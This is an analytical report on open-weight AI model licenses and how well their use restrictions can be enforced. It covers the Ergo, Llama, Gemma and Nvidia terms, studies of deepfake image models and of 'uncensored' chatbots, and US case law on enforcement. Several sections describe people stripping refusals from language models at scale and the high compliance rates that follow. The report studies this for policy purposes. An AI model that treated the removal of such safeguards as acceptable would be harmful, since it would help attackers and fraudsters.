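Amazon's launch post (2026) compares Ergo with 12 other models on 12 benchmarks covering programming, science, machine learning and office work. None of the benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or how much it could help an attacker. KIberblick, whose sources include the model card, mentions no safety tests either. Amazon may have done more safety work than it advertised, but it gave safety much less prominence than Meta did, and far less than OpenAI had with gpt-oss.

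The benchmark results suggest why testing would have been worthwhile. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Ergo solved 74.2% of tasks, compared with 56.6% for Muse Spark Open. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Ergo scored 46.2% and Muse Spark Open 5.1%. By Amazon's figures, Meta's claim to have the most capable American open-weight model held true for less than seven weeks. Ergo also did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of hosted models, on Amazon's private set of tasks.

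Finding and fixing a bug takes many of the same skills as finding and exploiting one. A strong score on a coding benchmark is therefore a good reason, though not proof of danger, to measure what a model can do in an attack. OpenAI measured this for gpt-oss by training a copy for hacking. The public would learn much more about Ergo's risk from an equivalent experiment than from the policy's ban on attacking computer systems.

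Amazon states in the policy that it did not evaluate Ergo for high-risk uses, which at least tells a hospital or an employer not to assume that someone has already checked. It would be even more useful to know what Amazon did evaluate.

### Nvidia's guardrail clause

Nvidia's older Open Model License Agreement was stricter than Amazon's license about guardrails. It automatically ended the license of anyone who disabled them. Under the Llama license, Meta may terminate the agreement after a breach but has to decide to do so. Nvidia's approach looks tougher, but Nvidia would have had just as much trouble detecting a breach.

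Nvidia seems to be moving away from contracts with conditions about guardrails. Its own large language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, is licensed under OpenMDW 1.1, a general license for AI models, rather than the older agreement. Other models come under a newer contract, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement. In a version dated April 2, NVIDIA (2026) describes the works it covers as "intended to be used permissively" and confirms that users may create and distribute modified versions.

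The newer agreement now applies to a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, according to Nvidia's catalog page *GLM-5.3 Flash*, which lists the MIT license as additional information. The older agreement is still on Nvidia's website and presumably still governs models that people downloaded under it, so the guardrail clause may remain in force for those models.

Nvidia's change came in the same month that Google moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0. Amazon adopted a ban on circumventing safeguards eight months later, so developers haven't all moved in the same direction.

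### Hosting revenue or misuse

The hosting clauses protect revenue. Amazon's clause lets hosts below the $20 million limit sell access to Ergo without a separate agreement. A clause designed to prevent misuse would be stricter with small hosts than with large ones. A large host has a legal department, a reputation and probably a team that deals with abuse, while a small host is more likely to have none of these. Amazon's clause also makes no exception for hosts above the limit that screen their customers carefully.

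Liquid AI is unusually frank about the reason for its own limit. It wants to encourage free use for research and for projects, including ones with many free users, but "preserve ability to charge" larger businesses. Amazon has the same incentive because it sells hosted models. It also offers the fastest version of Ergo, for now, only as a preview on its own Trainium chips.

The developers' businesses explain much of the variation between licenses. Nvidia sells chips to hosting companies, so it gains when more of them offer its models. Amazon rents out computing power and loses customers to those companies. Meta is in between. It sells access to hosted Muse models, but it launched Muse Spark Open with outside hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten, which it calls partners. Meta has not published what, if anything, those partners agreed to pay.

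A hosting clause could still help safety. When a large host asks for permission, Amazon could require it to keep logs, screen for abuse and cut off customers who break the policy, which would restore some of the control a developer loses by publishing the weights. Nothing public indicates that Amazon requires any of this, and a simple rule that every host must screen for abuse would be more effective.

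The bans on misuse may have some effect on companies that want to follow the rules, but they are harder to enforce than the hosting clause. Amazon can find unlicensed hosts by looking at public price lists, because a company that sells access to Ergo has to advertise, while a person who uses it to write phishing emails on a rented server does not. Even if Amazon cared about both kinds of terms equally, it would probably enforce the hosting clause far more often.

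The modified copies on Hugging Face are an exception, because they are public too. Amazon could ask the site to remove them without identifying any users. The request would cost little, though other people would probably upload new copies, as they did with the original LLaMA. But if Amazon pursues unlicensed hosts and leaves those copies alone, it will be hard to argue that the license's main purpose was to prevent misuse.

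## Prohibited uses after release: deepfake models, modified chatbots and dropped terms

Amazon released Ergo in December 2026, so there is little to learn yet from how people treat its license. Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's model for generating pictures from written descriptions, has a longer record. It came out in 2022 under a license that included a flow-down clause and prohibited a list of abuses, including exploiting or harming minors. Users have since published many thousands of modified versions, and researchers have counted how many are designed to make pictures of real people.

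### Where the clauses came from

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) made the fullest early argument for such licenses in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. They wrote that developers who worried about misuse had few options besides withholding a model, as OpenAI initially did with the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. Companies had published ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them, and governments were slow to write laws. A license would let a developer sue a user for breach of contract or for infringing the developer's rights.

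One sample clause, drafted to show what a license could prohibit, banned altering a person's likeness or voice to damage their reputation, which would cover many deepfakes. Others dealt with honest mistakes. For example, a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States would come with a ban on forecasting anywhere else. These clauses seem more likely to work, because forecasters in other regions have no wish to use a model that gets their weather wrong.

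Contractor and colleagues expected the clauses to deter misuse mainly through corporate lawyers. Large organizations review the license of any software they adopt, so the restrictions would be "self-enforced to avoid the risk of expensive litigation". For uses that are hard to detect, a developer could demand annual audits or regular reports. The sample license also let the developer post a notice of a violation on its website for a year.

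They acknowledged that an unenforced license could become one more way for a company to look ethical, and that an independent developer would struggle to sue a large corporation. They suggested public lists of violations and help from volunteer lawyers. They also mentioned the license for JSON, a common data format. It requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", a condition most users can persuade themselves they meet.

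This argument for deterrence applies much better to companies with legal departments than to individuals. Someone who makes sexual images of a classmate has no lawyer to review the license and probably doesn't expect a lawsuit from Stability AI.

### How widely they spread

Developers quickly adopted licenses with use restrictions. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted the models on Hugging Face released under the ready-made Responsible AI Licenses.

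| Date | Models under Responsible AI Licenses | Share of models with a stated license |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

By January 2024 only Apache 2.0 was more common, at 38%. Another 3,566 models had the Llama 2 license. McDuff and colleagues also compared seven use-restricting licenses and found that nearly all prohibited harming minors.

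Many of the people who uploaded the 41,700 models probably didn't choose a Responsible AI License themselves. Because of Stable Diffusion, image generators were the most common type of model under these licenses, and anyone who uploaded a modified version had to keep the terms. One choice by Stability AI could therefore add thousands of models to the count. Measured by downloads, Responsible AI Licenses came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

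The trend continued for at least another year. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models whose licenses had acceptable-use policies were gaining share of downloads, mostly from models whose licenses had none. This was before Google moved Gemma to Apache 2.0.

### Deepfake models

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image of an identifiable person. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for models made to produce deepfakes. Most of those they found were small add-on files that adapt a base model such as Stable Diffusion to one person's face.

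They first collected every Civitai model with the tag "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. The tag was not limited to well-known people. More than 1,000 of the models had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one of those subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers.

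One account had uploaded 975 of the models, but about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model each, so banning the most active accounts would slow the supply but not end it.

Hawkins and colleagues then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 reasonably popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer image model from Black Forest Labs. The table shows how many they judged to be deepfake models.

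| Base model | On Hugging Face | On Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

About 96% of these deepfake models depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined on Hugging Face mentioned the subject's consent.

For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they inferred each model's purpose from what its uploader had written. About 15% of the Celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had explicit tags. Uploaders had a reason not to state a sexual purpose, since Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people. The study also can't show how many images people made, because a single download may have led to none or to thousands. The count also leaves out models that people shared privately.

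A deepfake model doesn't necessarily breach Stable Diffusion's license, because someone could use it for a harmless portrait. But using it to make sexual images of someone without their consent would very likely violate the anti-harassment clauses that are standard in these licenses. The license did not stop people from building and sharing tools for making such images.

### What hosting sites did

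Stable Diffusion's license is the same wherever people download the model, but the share of deepfake models was about 40 times as high on Civitai as on Hugging Face. The sites' own rules may explain part of the gap. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Civitai prohibited showing real people in a suggestive way but had no clear rule against models of real people. An uploader could therefore post a model of an actress as long as the sample pictures weren't suggestive.

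Other differences between the sites matter too. Civitai attracts hobbyists who want to make pictures of people, and Hawkins and colleagues counted only add-on files there, the type most deepfake makers use. Almost 200 deepfake models were still on Hugging Face in December 2024, so it didn't enforce its rule very strictly.

Civitai's handling of depictions of minors is stronger evidence because it involves one site and the same base models. Civitai prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors and checked for them. It reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material and was removing roughly five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found tens of thousands of models on the site depicting adults, but none for making photorealistic images of minors.

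Stable Diffusion's license had prohibited harming minors since 2022, but it was Civitai's checks on uploads that kept such models off a popular public site. People may still have made them and shared them elsewhere, and abusers can also misuse general-purpose models. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. Nobody knows how many of those deepfakes came from open-weight models.

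Payment companies could pressure a site like Civitai, because its users buy a virtual currency called Buzz with real money. They would have much less influence over the people who make the models. All the Celebrity models together had earned tips worth about $1,500, so most uploaders were evidently not motivated by money.

### What criminal law and regulators did

When the Oxford study appeared in May 2025, the law had large gaps. Britain had banned sharing sexual deepfakes but not yet creating them, although the government had said it intended to ban that too. Several US states had their own rules, and the EU required hosts to have a procedure for removing illegal content after a complaint.

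The EU has since gone further by banning AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. EU lawmakers added it to the AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus.

A ban of this kind applies whether or not the model's developer wants to sue, and whether the app's model has a restrictive or a permissive license. It is much too early to know how well regulators will enforce it. Enforcement will be easier against a company that advertises an app than against a person who runs a model at home, and licenses are also weakest against home users.

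### Chatbots that no longer refuse

Users have modified language models on a similar scale, mostly to stop them from refusing requests. People usually call these models "uncensored". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories of them from 1,303 accounts on Hugging Face as of September 2025.

Sokhansanj tested whether the labels were accurate by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300 its grades for whether a model had complied almost always matched Sokhansanj's.

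Users had downloaded the modified models at least 43.1 million times. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, because one person can download the same file repeatedly. Models from just five accounts made up about 61% of the downloads.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) provides a newer and broader count, covering 12,360 Hugging Face repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. Only 3,471 were original modified models. Another 8,164 were copies compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers, and most of the rest were merged models.

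The researchers searched and sorted differently, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure growth. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", for example, which could also bring up models made for harmless fiction. 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort its results and didn't check the sorting against human judgments.

The copies make removal much less effective. One account had published 936 converted models. When its profile was no longer on Hugging Face, copies of the models were still available from other accounts.

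### How people use the modified chatbots

A modified model isn't itself evidence of harm, because security researchers, novelists and people tired of refusals use them too. 10a Labs therefore also looked for software built on these models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes. The 25% figure is rough because a language model made these judgments as well.

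There is less evidence from users themselves. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions people on X who said they had made pornography with modified models, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives. These claims may be boasts, and the people who make them are unlikely to be typical users.

The evidence about criminal services is firmer. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, traced one to an uncensored variant of Llama 2, whose license prohibited crime and malware. Another service used an OpenAI model, and two of OpenAI's models were better than the Llama variant at producing malicious code and phishing emails. OpenAI could close an account once it noticed misuse, but that power had not kept criminals from using its models either.

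### Restrictive and permissive models compared

If use restrictions discouraged people from removing refusals, modified versions of Llama and Gemma should be rarer than those of comparable models under permissive licenses. The shares below, based on 10a Labs figures, allow only a rough comparison because 10a Labs reports Western and Chinese models separately and could not identify the base model of every repository.

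| Model family | Usual terms in this period | Approximate share of modified models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Use restrictions | 30% |
| Qwen | Apache 2.0 | 30% |
| Gemma | Use restrictions | 10% |
| Mistral | Apache 2.0 | 9% |

The two restricted families account for about 40% of the total, and the two permissive ones for nearly as much, so the table shows no sign that people avoided the restricted models. Some effect is still possible, because Llama might have had an even larger share under Apache 2.0. Sokhansanj attributes about half of all modified models to Llama, but that figure may be too high because the method assigned models with a "llama" tag to the family.

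Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Sokhansanj found that Qwen's share rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterward, which would fit a move toward permissive licenses. But Gemma's share also rose over the same period, from 4.2% to 11.9%, while Google's restrictions were still in force. 10a Labs attributes the rise of Chinese models mainly to Qwen's widespread use, and Sokhansanj suggests that Gemma's range of sizes made it convenient.

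Ease of modification seems to matter more than the license. From January 2024 to October 2025, people published about 89 original modified models a month. The figure rose to about 338 after a tool released in November 2025 automated most of the work. No change in the major licenses can explain this increase. Application developers also mostly chose modified models that were easy to install.

In a few cases, the terms seem to have influenced somebody. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of models with their refusals removed, published modified versions of Gemma 4 but withheld those of Gemma 2, because Google's old policy prohibits attempts to get around safety filters. This is close to an ideal comparison, since the same researcher treated two generations of one company's models differently because of the license. But withholding the Gemma 2 versions achieved little, because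 other people's modified versions were already on Hugging Face.

A commercial example supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned an uncensored model based on Mistral Small, which Mistral had released under Apache 2.0. A company that openly advertises a model without refusals would have good reason to avoid Llama 4, whose license bans removing safety measures. But Venice.ai may have picked Mistral Small simply because it was a good model of the right size.

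### Terms that disappear along the way

A restriction can only deter people who know about it. Flow-down clauses are meant to inform later users by requiring anyone who redistributes a model to pass on its terms, and three studies have checked how often this happens.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined 320,065 cases on Hugging Face in which someone had built a new model from an existing one. In 15% of them, the new model had a different license from its parent. The changes mostly went from restrictive licenses to more open ones. The Gemma license most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, a change Google's terms don't allow.

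Laufer and colleagues suggest that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness is at least as likely an explanation in many cases. About 30% of derivative models had automatically generated descriptions, so some uploaders may not have thought about the license. The other 85% of models kept their parent's license, which is better than one might expect from unchecked volunteers.

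Much more gets lost when developers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, started with 1.6 million models and selected 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub for Python code that named those models, then analyzed the code to confirm that it ran them and didn't just mention them in a comment. This left 136,375 projects, many of which used more than one model.

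They then compared each model's license with the license of the project that used it and found a conflict in 35.5% of 362,424 pairings. In 85% of the conflicts, a project under a permissive license used a model under a machine-learning license, the category that includes most licenses with use restrictions. Only 0.4% of the projects that used such a model kept that type of license.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues also applied two existing compatibility tables to the same stage and got rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. They argue that those tables miss the conflicts because they were designed for ordinary software, which rarely comes with use restrictions. That criticism is fair, but their own rule may be too strict. It assumes that an application must include the model's terms, but many projects contain only a few lines of code that fetch the model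 from Hugging Face. A developer can put that code under the MIT license without changing Llama's terms.

The study is therefore better evidence that people overlook the restrictions than that a third of these pairings break the law. Someone who installs a free writing assistant from GitHub will probably see the assistant's MIT license and never learn that the model inside has a list of prohibited uses. Whether the model's developer could enforce that list against them is a separate legal question.

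The follow-up, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people also often fail to meet the much lighter conditions of permissive licenses, such as including the license text and a copyright notice. Of 4,077 models labeled with a permissive license, 95.8% did not include the full text. Only 5.75% of the applications that used models with the right notices preserved those notices.

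Developers of AI software thus ignore conditions that would take almost no effort to meet. Most of them probably never read the license, so the 0.4% figure is not evidence that they reject Meta's or Google's prohibitions. They do better with their own work, as about 74% of the GitHub applications in the second study had a complete license and copyright notice.

### What a fair comparison would need

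All of this evidence is about people who violated the licenses. It doesn't include anyone who read Stable Diffusion's license and decided not to make a deepfake. Even if there were very many violations, the licenses may have prevented others.

A fair comparison of similar models under different terms would account for each model's total number of derivatives. The 10a Labs figures imply roughly 1,200 modified Gemma repositories, and Google counted 100,000 Gemma variants at about the same time, so around 1% of variants had lost their refusals. The same calculation for Qwen would make this figure informative.

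Google's change of license offers the best opportunity for such a test, but the 10a Labs data end just before it. Researchers could compare the first six months of Gemma 3, under the old terms, with the first six months of Gemma 4, under Apache 2.0. They would also have to follow Qwen over the same two periods, because the tool that appeared in November 2025 made every model easier to modify. If the share of modified variants rose from 1% to 3% for both Gemma and Qwen, Google's old restrictions would seem to have made little difference. If it rose from 1% to 3% for Qwen but to 6% for Gemma, the restrictions had probably deterred some people.

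Even that test would measure modified models, not harm. To measure harm, researchers would need fraud cases, abuse reports or police records that identify the model involved, but most victims of a phishing email can't tell which model wrote it. Researchers would also have to count misuse across all models, because a scammer can switch from Gemma to Mistral and continue.

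## Whether a developer could enforce the terms in court

Suppose a California company releases an open-weight model under a license that prohibits fraud. A hobbyist trains the refusals out of it and uploads the result to a public site without including the license. A stranger downloads the modified model, runs it at home and uses it to write emails that appear to come from a bank. Forty people lose a total of $300,000. A reporter tells the company about the fraud, and the company decides to sue.

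To enforce its terms in court, a developer would have to find the person who broke them, prove which model wrote the text in question, choose a legal claim and win a remedy that matters. It might well be the first to try. As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on a prohibited-use clause for model weights, so any forecast has to rely on older cases about software and websites.

### Finding the stranger and identifying the model

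A developer has no logs when someone runs its model on a home computer to write fraudulent emails. American courts allow lawsuits against unnamed defendants, and the developer could ask for an order requiring an email provider or bank to hand over records. That may work against a careless fraudster in the same country. The police would usually have a better chance, since they can get search warrants and prosecutors don't need to know which program wrote the emails.

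The company needs to know whether its own model was used, because the license covers only that model. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) explain that safeguards can't block every scam because a phishing email can look identical to a harmless one. This also makes the source of an email hard to prove. The best evidence would be a copy of the weights on the stranger's computer, which an expert could compare with the original, but a criminal case would probably be under way by the time anyone had seized the computer.

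### Whether copyright protects weights

Copyright is the more attractive claim because it applies to everyone, including people who never accepted a license. But the company can use it only if copyright protects the weights, and Henderson and Lemley think it probably doesn't.

American copyright law requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the machine determines how they are carried out. Henderson and Lemley argue that training a model is much the same. They add that copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and that weights are essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

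One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer wrote the source code from which a compiler produced the object code, while nobody writes weights. This is a good answer, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because a developer that spends months shaping how a model talks has more control over the result than someone who types a single prompt. A judge might count that in the developer's favor.

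A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. But developers own little of that data, the United States has no separate database right, and collecting nearly everything on the web is not a creative selection. The software that runs a model is probably protected by copyright, but a user can run the model with a different program, such as llama.cpp.

A developer could also argue that the weights contain a copy of text it owns. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try this, because writers and artists who sue AI companies make the same argument against them. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies* (2026) discusses a Munich court's preliminary ruling of July 31, 2026, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought over the music generator Suno. A finding that weights contain a copy of a song would help the songwriter, but it wouldn't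 give the developer any rights in the weights.

### Conditions and promises

If a court accepted that copyright protects the weights, it would still have to decide whether the ban the stranger broke was a condition of the license or only a promise, which lawyers call a covenant. Only breaking a condition can amount to copyright infringement. The same question arises with OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss.

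The Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the best precedent for developers. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. The company Kamind allegedly copied some of the project's files into a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes. The trial court held that Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract. It could presume irreparable harm in a copyright case but not in a contract case, so it refused a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case continues.

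The appeals court disagreed because the license allowed copying and modification "provided that" users met certain requirements, and under California law those words usually create a condition. The judges also said Jacobsen had an economic interest to protect even though the software was free, since credit could bring a project users and improvements. They did not grant him an injunction, but sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider it. They also noted that a 2006 Supreme Court decision had put the presumption of harm in doubt.

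Two years later, in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set a limit that matters more for the fraud example. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft for its customers. Blizzard, which made the game, banned such programs in its terms. It argued that players who used one infringed its copyright, because running the game copied it into their computers' memory.

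The judges held that the ban on Glider was a promise. Nothing in Blizzard's terms made the license depend on it, and under Delaware law, which governed those terms, courts prefer to read an ambiguous term as a promise. The judges also held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's rights, such as copying, distributing or modifying the work. Otherwise, they wrote, a software company could turn "any disfavored conduct during software use" into copyright infringement.

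In an example from case law, a publisher lets someone make one copy of a book on the condition that they don't read the last ten pages. If they make a hundred copies, they infringe the copyright. If they make one copy and read to the end, they only breach the contract, because copyright doesn't give the publisher control over reading.

The remedies differ a great deal, as the Ninth Circuit explained in a footnote.

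| | Copyright infringement | Breach of contract |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Actual losses and the infringer's profits, or a set amount of up to $150,000 per work | Generally only the actual loss |
| Court orders | Injunctions and seizure of infringing copies | Injunctions possible, but with no presumption of harm |
| People who never accepted the terms | Liable if they infringe | Generally not liable |

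The stranger's emails have no more to do with copying or changing the weights than Glider had to do with copying the game. The company could reply that downloading a model in order to commit fraud is itself unauthorized copying. That argument is somewhat better than Blizzard's, but it would still let a developer treat any use it disliked as infringement. Careful drafting wouldn't solve this problem, because putting "provided that" in front of a ban on fraud doesn't connect fraud to one of the copyright owner's rights.

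The hobbyist is a better target for a copyright claim because removing the refusals meant modifying the weights, and uploading the result meant distributing them. If the license made permission to distribute depend on including its text, leaving it out would closely resemble what happened in *Jacobsen*. A ban on removing safety measures is also more closely connected to copyright than a ban on fraud, because a user who fine-tunes a model to remove them is modifying it. But suing the hobbyist wouldn't stop the stranger, who already has a copy.

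The court did uphold part of a ruling for Blizzard on a different claim, that Glider illegally got around Warden, the program Blizzard used to keep bots off its servers. That claim would probably fail for open weights, because there is no server to protect and the user already has the whole file. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Copyright Office has also taken the position that getting around a model's guardrails, including through fine-tuning, doesn't violate the law against circumvention. Henderson and Lemley expect computer-hacking law to be no more useful. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people with lawful access to a computer system don't violate the main federal hacking statute merely by using it in a forbidden way.

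### Whether there is a contract at all

A contract claim doesn't depend on copyright in the weights, but it requires an agreement. Henderson and Lemley report that courts generally enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but not terms that merely appear on a website. Terms fall in between if a notice beside a button says that anyone who continues accepts them.

Official downloads of Llama and Stable Diffusion require users to click to accept the license, so Meta could probably show that a company downloading Llama from its page had agreed to the terms. Someone who got a copy elsewhere without clicking to accept may never have heard of the original developer. The Llama license treats using the model as acceptance, but a court would probably still ask whether the user had reasonable notice of the terms. In 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright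 Data, a company that collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could do so without logging in or having an account.

A flow-down clause is meant to deal with this problem, but it works only if each person in the chain follows it. If the hobbyist accepted the license and then left it out of the upload, the company can sue the hobbyist, but the breach doesn't create a contract between the company and the stranger. Henderson and Lemley note that courts have sometimes held the next user of a piece of software to its terms, generally when the terms came with the software and appeared on that user's screen. A file of weights doesn't display its terms, and people who reuse models often drop the license.

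Even if the stranger had clicked "I accept", the company would struggle to show a loss, because the $300,000 was the victims' money. It could claim the cost of its investigation, or argue that news stories about the fraud had damaged its reputation, though that damage would be hard to measure. A license could set a fixed payment for each breach, but courts generally refuse to enforce an amount that looks like a punishment. Terminating the license would do little to stop the stranger from using a copy on a private machine.

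### When copyright law overrides a contract

State law governs contracts, but federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts usually ask whether a claim involves an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, and they disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as one.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that copyright law did not override a claim for breach of a software license, because a contract binds only the people who made it. Many other courts have followed that ruling. The appeals court in New York was much less willing to enforce website terms in a 2022 case between Genius and Google. Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court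 threw out the claim because the terms tried to control copying, which copyright law already governs.

In 2024, Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco took a broader approach in the social network X's suit against Bright Data for collecting public posts. He concluded that X's terms interfered with the purposes of copyright law. X didn't own its users' posts, and by enforcing the terms it would "entrench its own private copyright system".

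A court could therefore reject a developer's copyright claim because no human wrote the weights, and then reject its contract claim because the license is an attempt to create the protection that copyright law doesn't provide.

Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to be most damaging for bans on training competing models, such as the one in the Llama 2 license. They think bans on harmful uses, particularly narrow ones, are more likely to survive. A ban on fraud, for instance, protects people from deception and has little to do with copying. Judge Alsup wrote that privacy laws, for example, should survive preemption. In the stranger's case, preemption is probably a smaller problem than the missing agreement and the lack of provable damages.

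### The case against relying on the terms

Henderson and Lemley conclude that use restrictions on open-weight models are mostly unenforceable. They allow that a court could enforce a narrow term against someone who actually agreed to it, especially if the court follows *ProCD*. But they urge developers and lawmakers not to rely on that until a court has ruled.

As of early 2025, no developer was known to have gone to court over a breach of its responsible-use terms, although there had been many opportunities. For instance, many people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued website owners over open models modified to make such images, but that suit sought to enforce public law rather than a developer's license terms.

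Henderson and Lemley don't think cost explains the lack of lawsuits, because the developers are among the richest companies in the world. But their wealth doesn't seem to rule out cost as an explanation, since a company that can afford a lawsuit still has little reason to bring one that would recover almost nothing.

Their other explanation is more convincing. AI companies train their models on text from websites, some of which prohibit this in their terms. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce terms posted online would help those websites sue it. If the developer failed to persuade the court, the ruling could weaken every other term in its licenses, including the commercial ones.

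They also argue that unenforceable terms do harm:

- Honest researchers may avoid testing a model's safeguards because the license bans removing them, while criminals ignore the ban. The Llama 3.2 policy, for example, has no exception for good-faith research.
- The public and lawmakers may believe that someone can act against misuse when nobody can.
- Some bans, such as a blanket ban on medical diagnosis, could prevent useful work.

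They would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly, since laws go through a political process while a company writes its license alone. But they acknowledge that an enforceable license could cover some harms that a law can't, because the US Constitution prevents the government from banning much hate speech and disinformation.

California's AI Transparency Act combines license terms with statutory duties. Developers must require licensees to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed it. Henderson and Lemley doubt these requirements will achieve much if the licenses are unenforceable. But the act also requires the licensee to stop using the system after the license is revoked, and a court may be able to enforce that duty under the statute even if the license is unenforceable.

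*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding problematic terms and penalizing the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. A penalty would give developers a reason to leave out bans they can't enforce.

### What the terms can still achieve

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is the argument Contractor and colleagues made in 2020 that corporate lawyers will follow the terms to avoid a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley accept that this can happen even when a term's enforceability is doubtful, and report having seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law wouldn't enforce it. Neither fear of a lawsuit nor this sense of obligation is likely to stop a fraudster.

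A developer can also ask the site hosting a model to remove it. GitHub removed copies of the original LLaMA after Meta's notice without first deciding whether weights have an author. A host that removes material after a copyright notice protects itself from liability, so it has little reason to contest the notice. In the example, the company could probably get the hobbyist's upload taken down within days, at very little cost.

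The weakness of a copyright takedown notice is that the person who uploaded the model can object. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up on its notices as copies spread and recipients began to contest them. If a developer persists after an objection, it might have to prove in court that it owns a copyright in the weights. A host can avoid that question by banning a type of model under its own rules, which don't depend on copyright.

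The terms could also support an injunction, which may be more useful than money when losses are hard to measure. An injunction would add little against the stranger, who already faces prison for fraud. It could matter a good deal against a registered company that had downloaded the model from the official page and was selling a phishing tool built on it. The developer would know whom to sue and could prove that the company had accepted the license. The court could order the company to stop selling the tool, and the company would be in contempt if it ignored the order. This is probably the strongest case a developer could bring over a prohibited use, but it is quite unlike the typical misuse of a downloaded model.

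### The Cursor and Kimi dispute

Developers have been quicker to complain about credit and money. On March 19, 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model. Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) reported that a developer soon found evidence that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

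Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT license with one added condition, quoted in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. A product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the model's name in its interface. Cursor's interface displayed only the name Composer 2.

Identifying the model was easier than tracing a phishing email. According to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, the developer, known as Fynn, found an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5", and a post about it on X drew 444,000 views within a day. Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then reported that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model, was identical to Kimi's. Du publicly asked a Cursor co-founder why the company wasn't respecting the license or paying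 fees.

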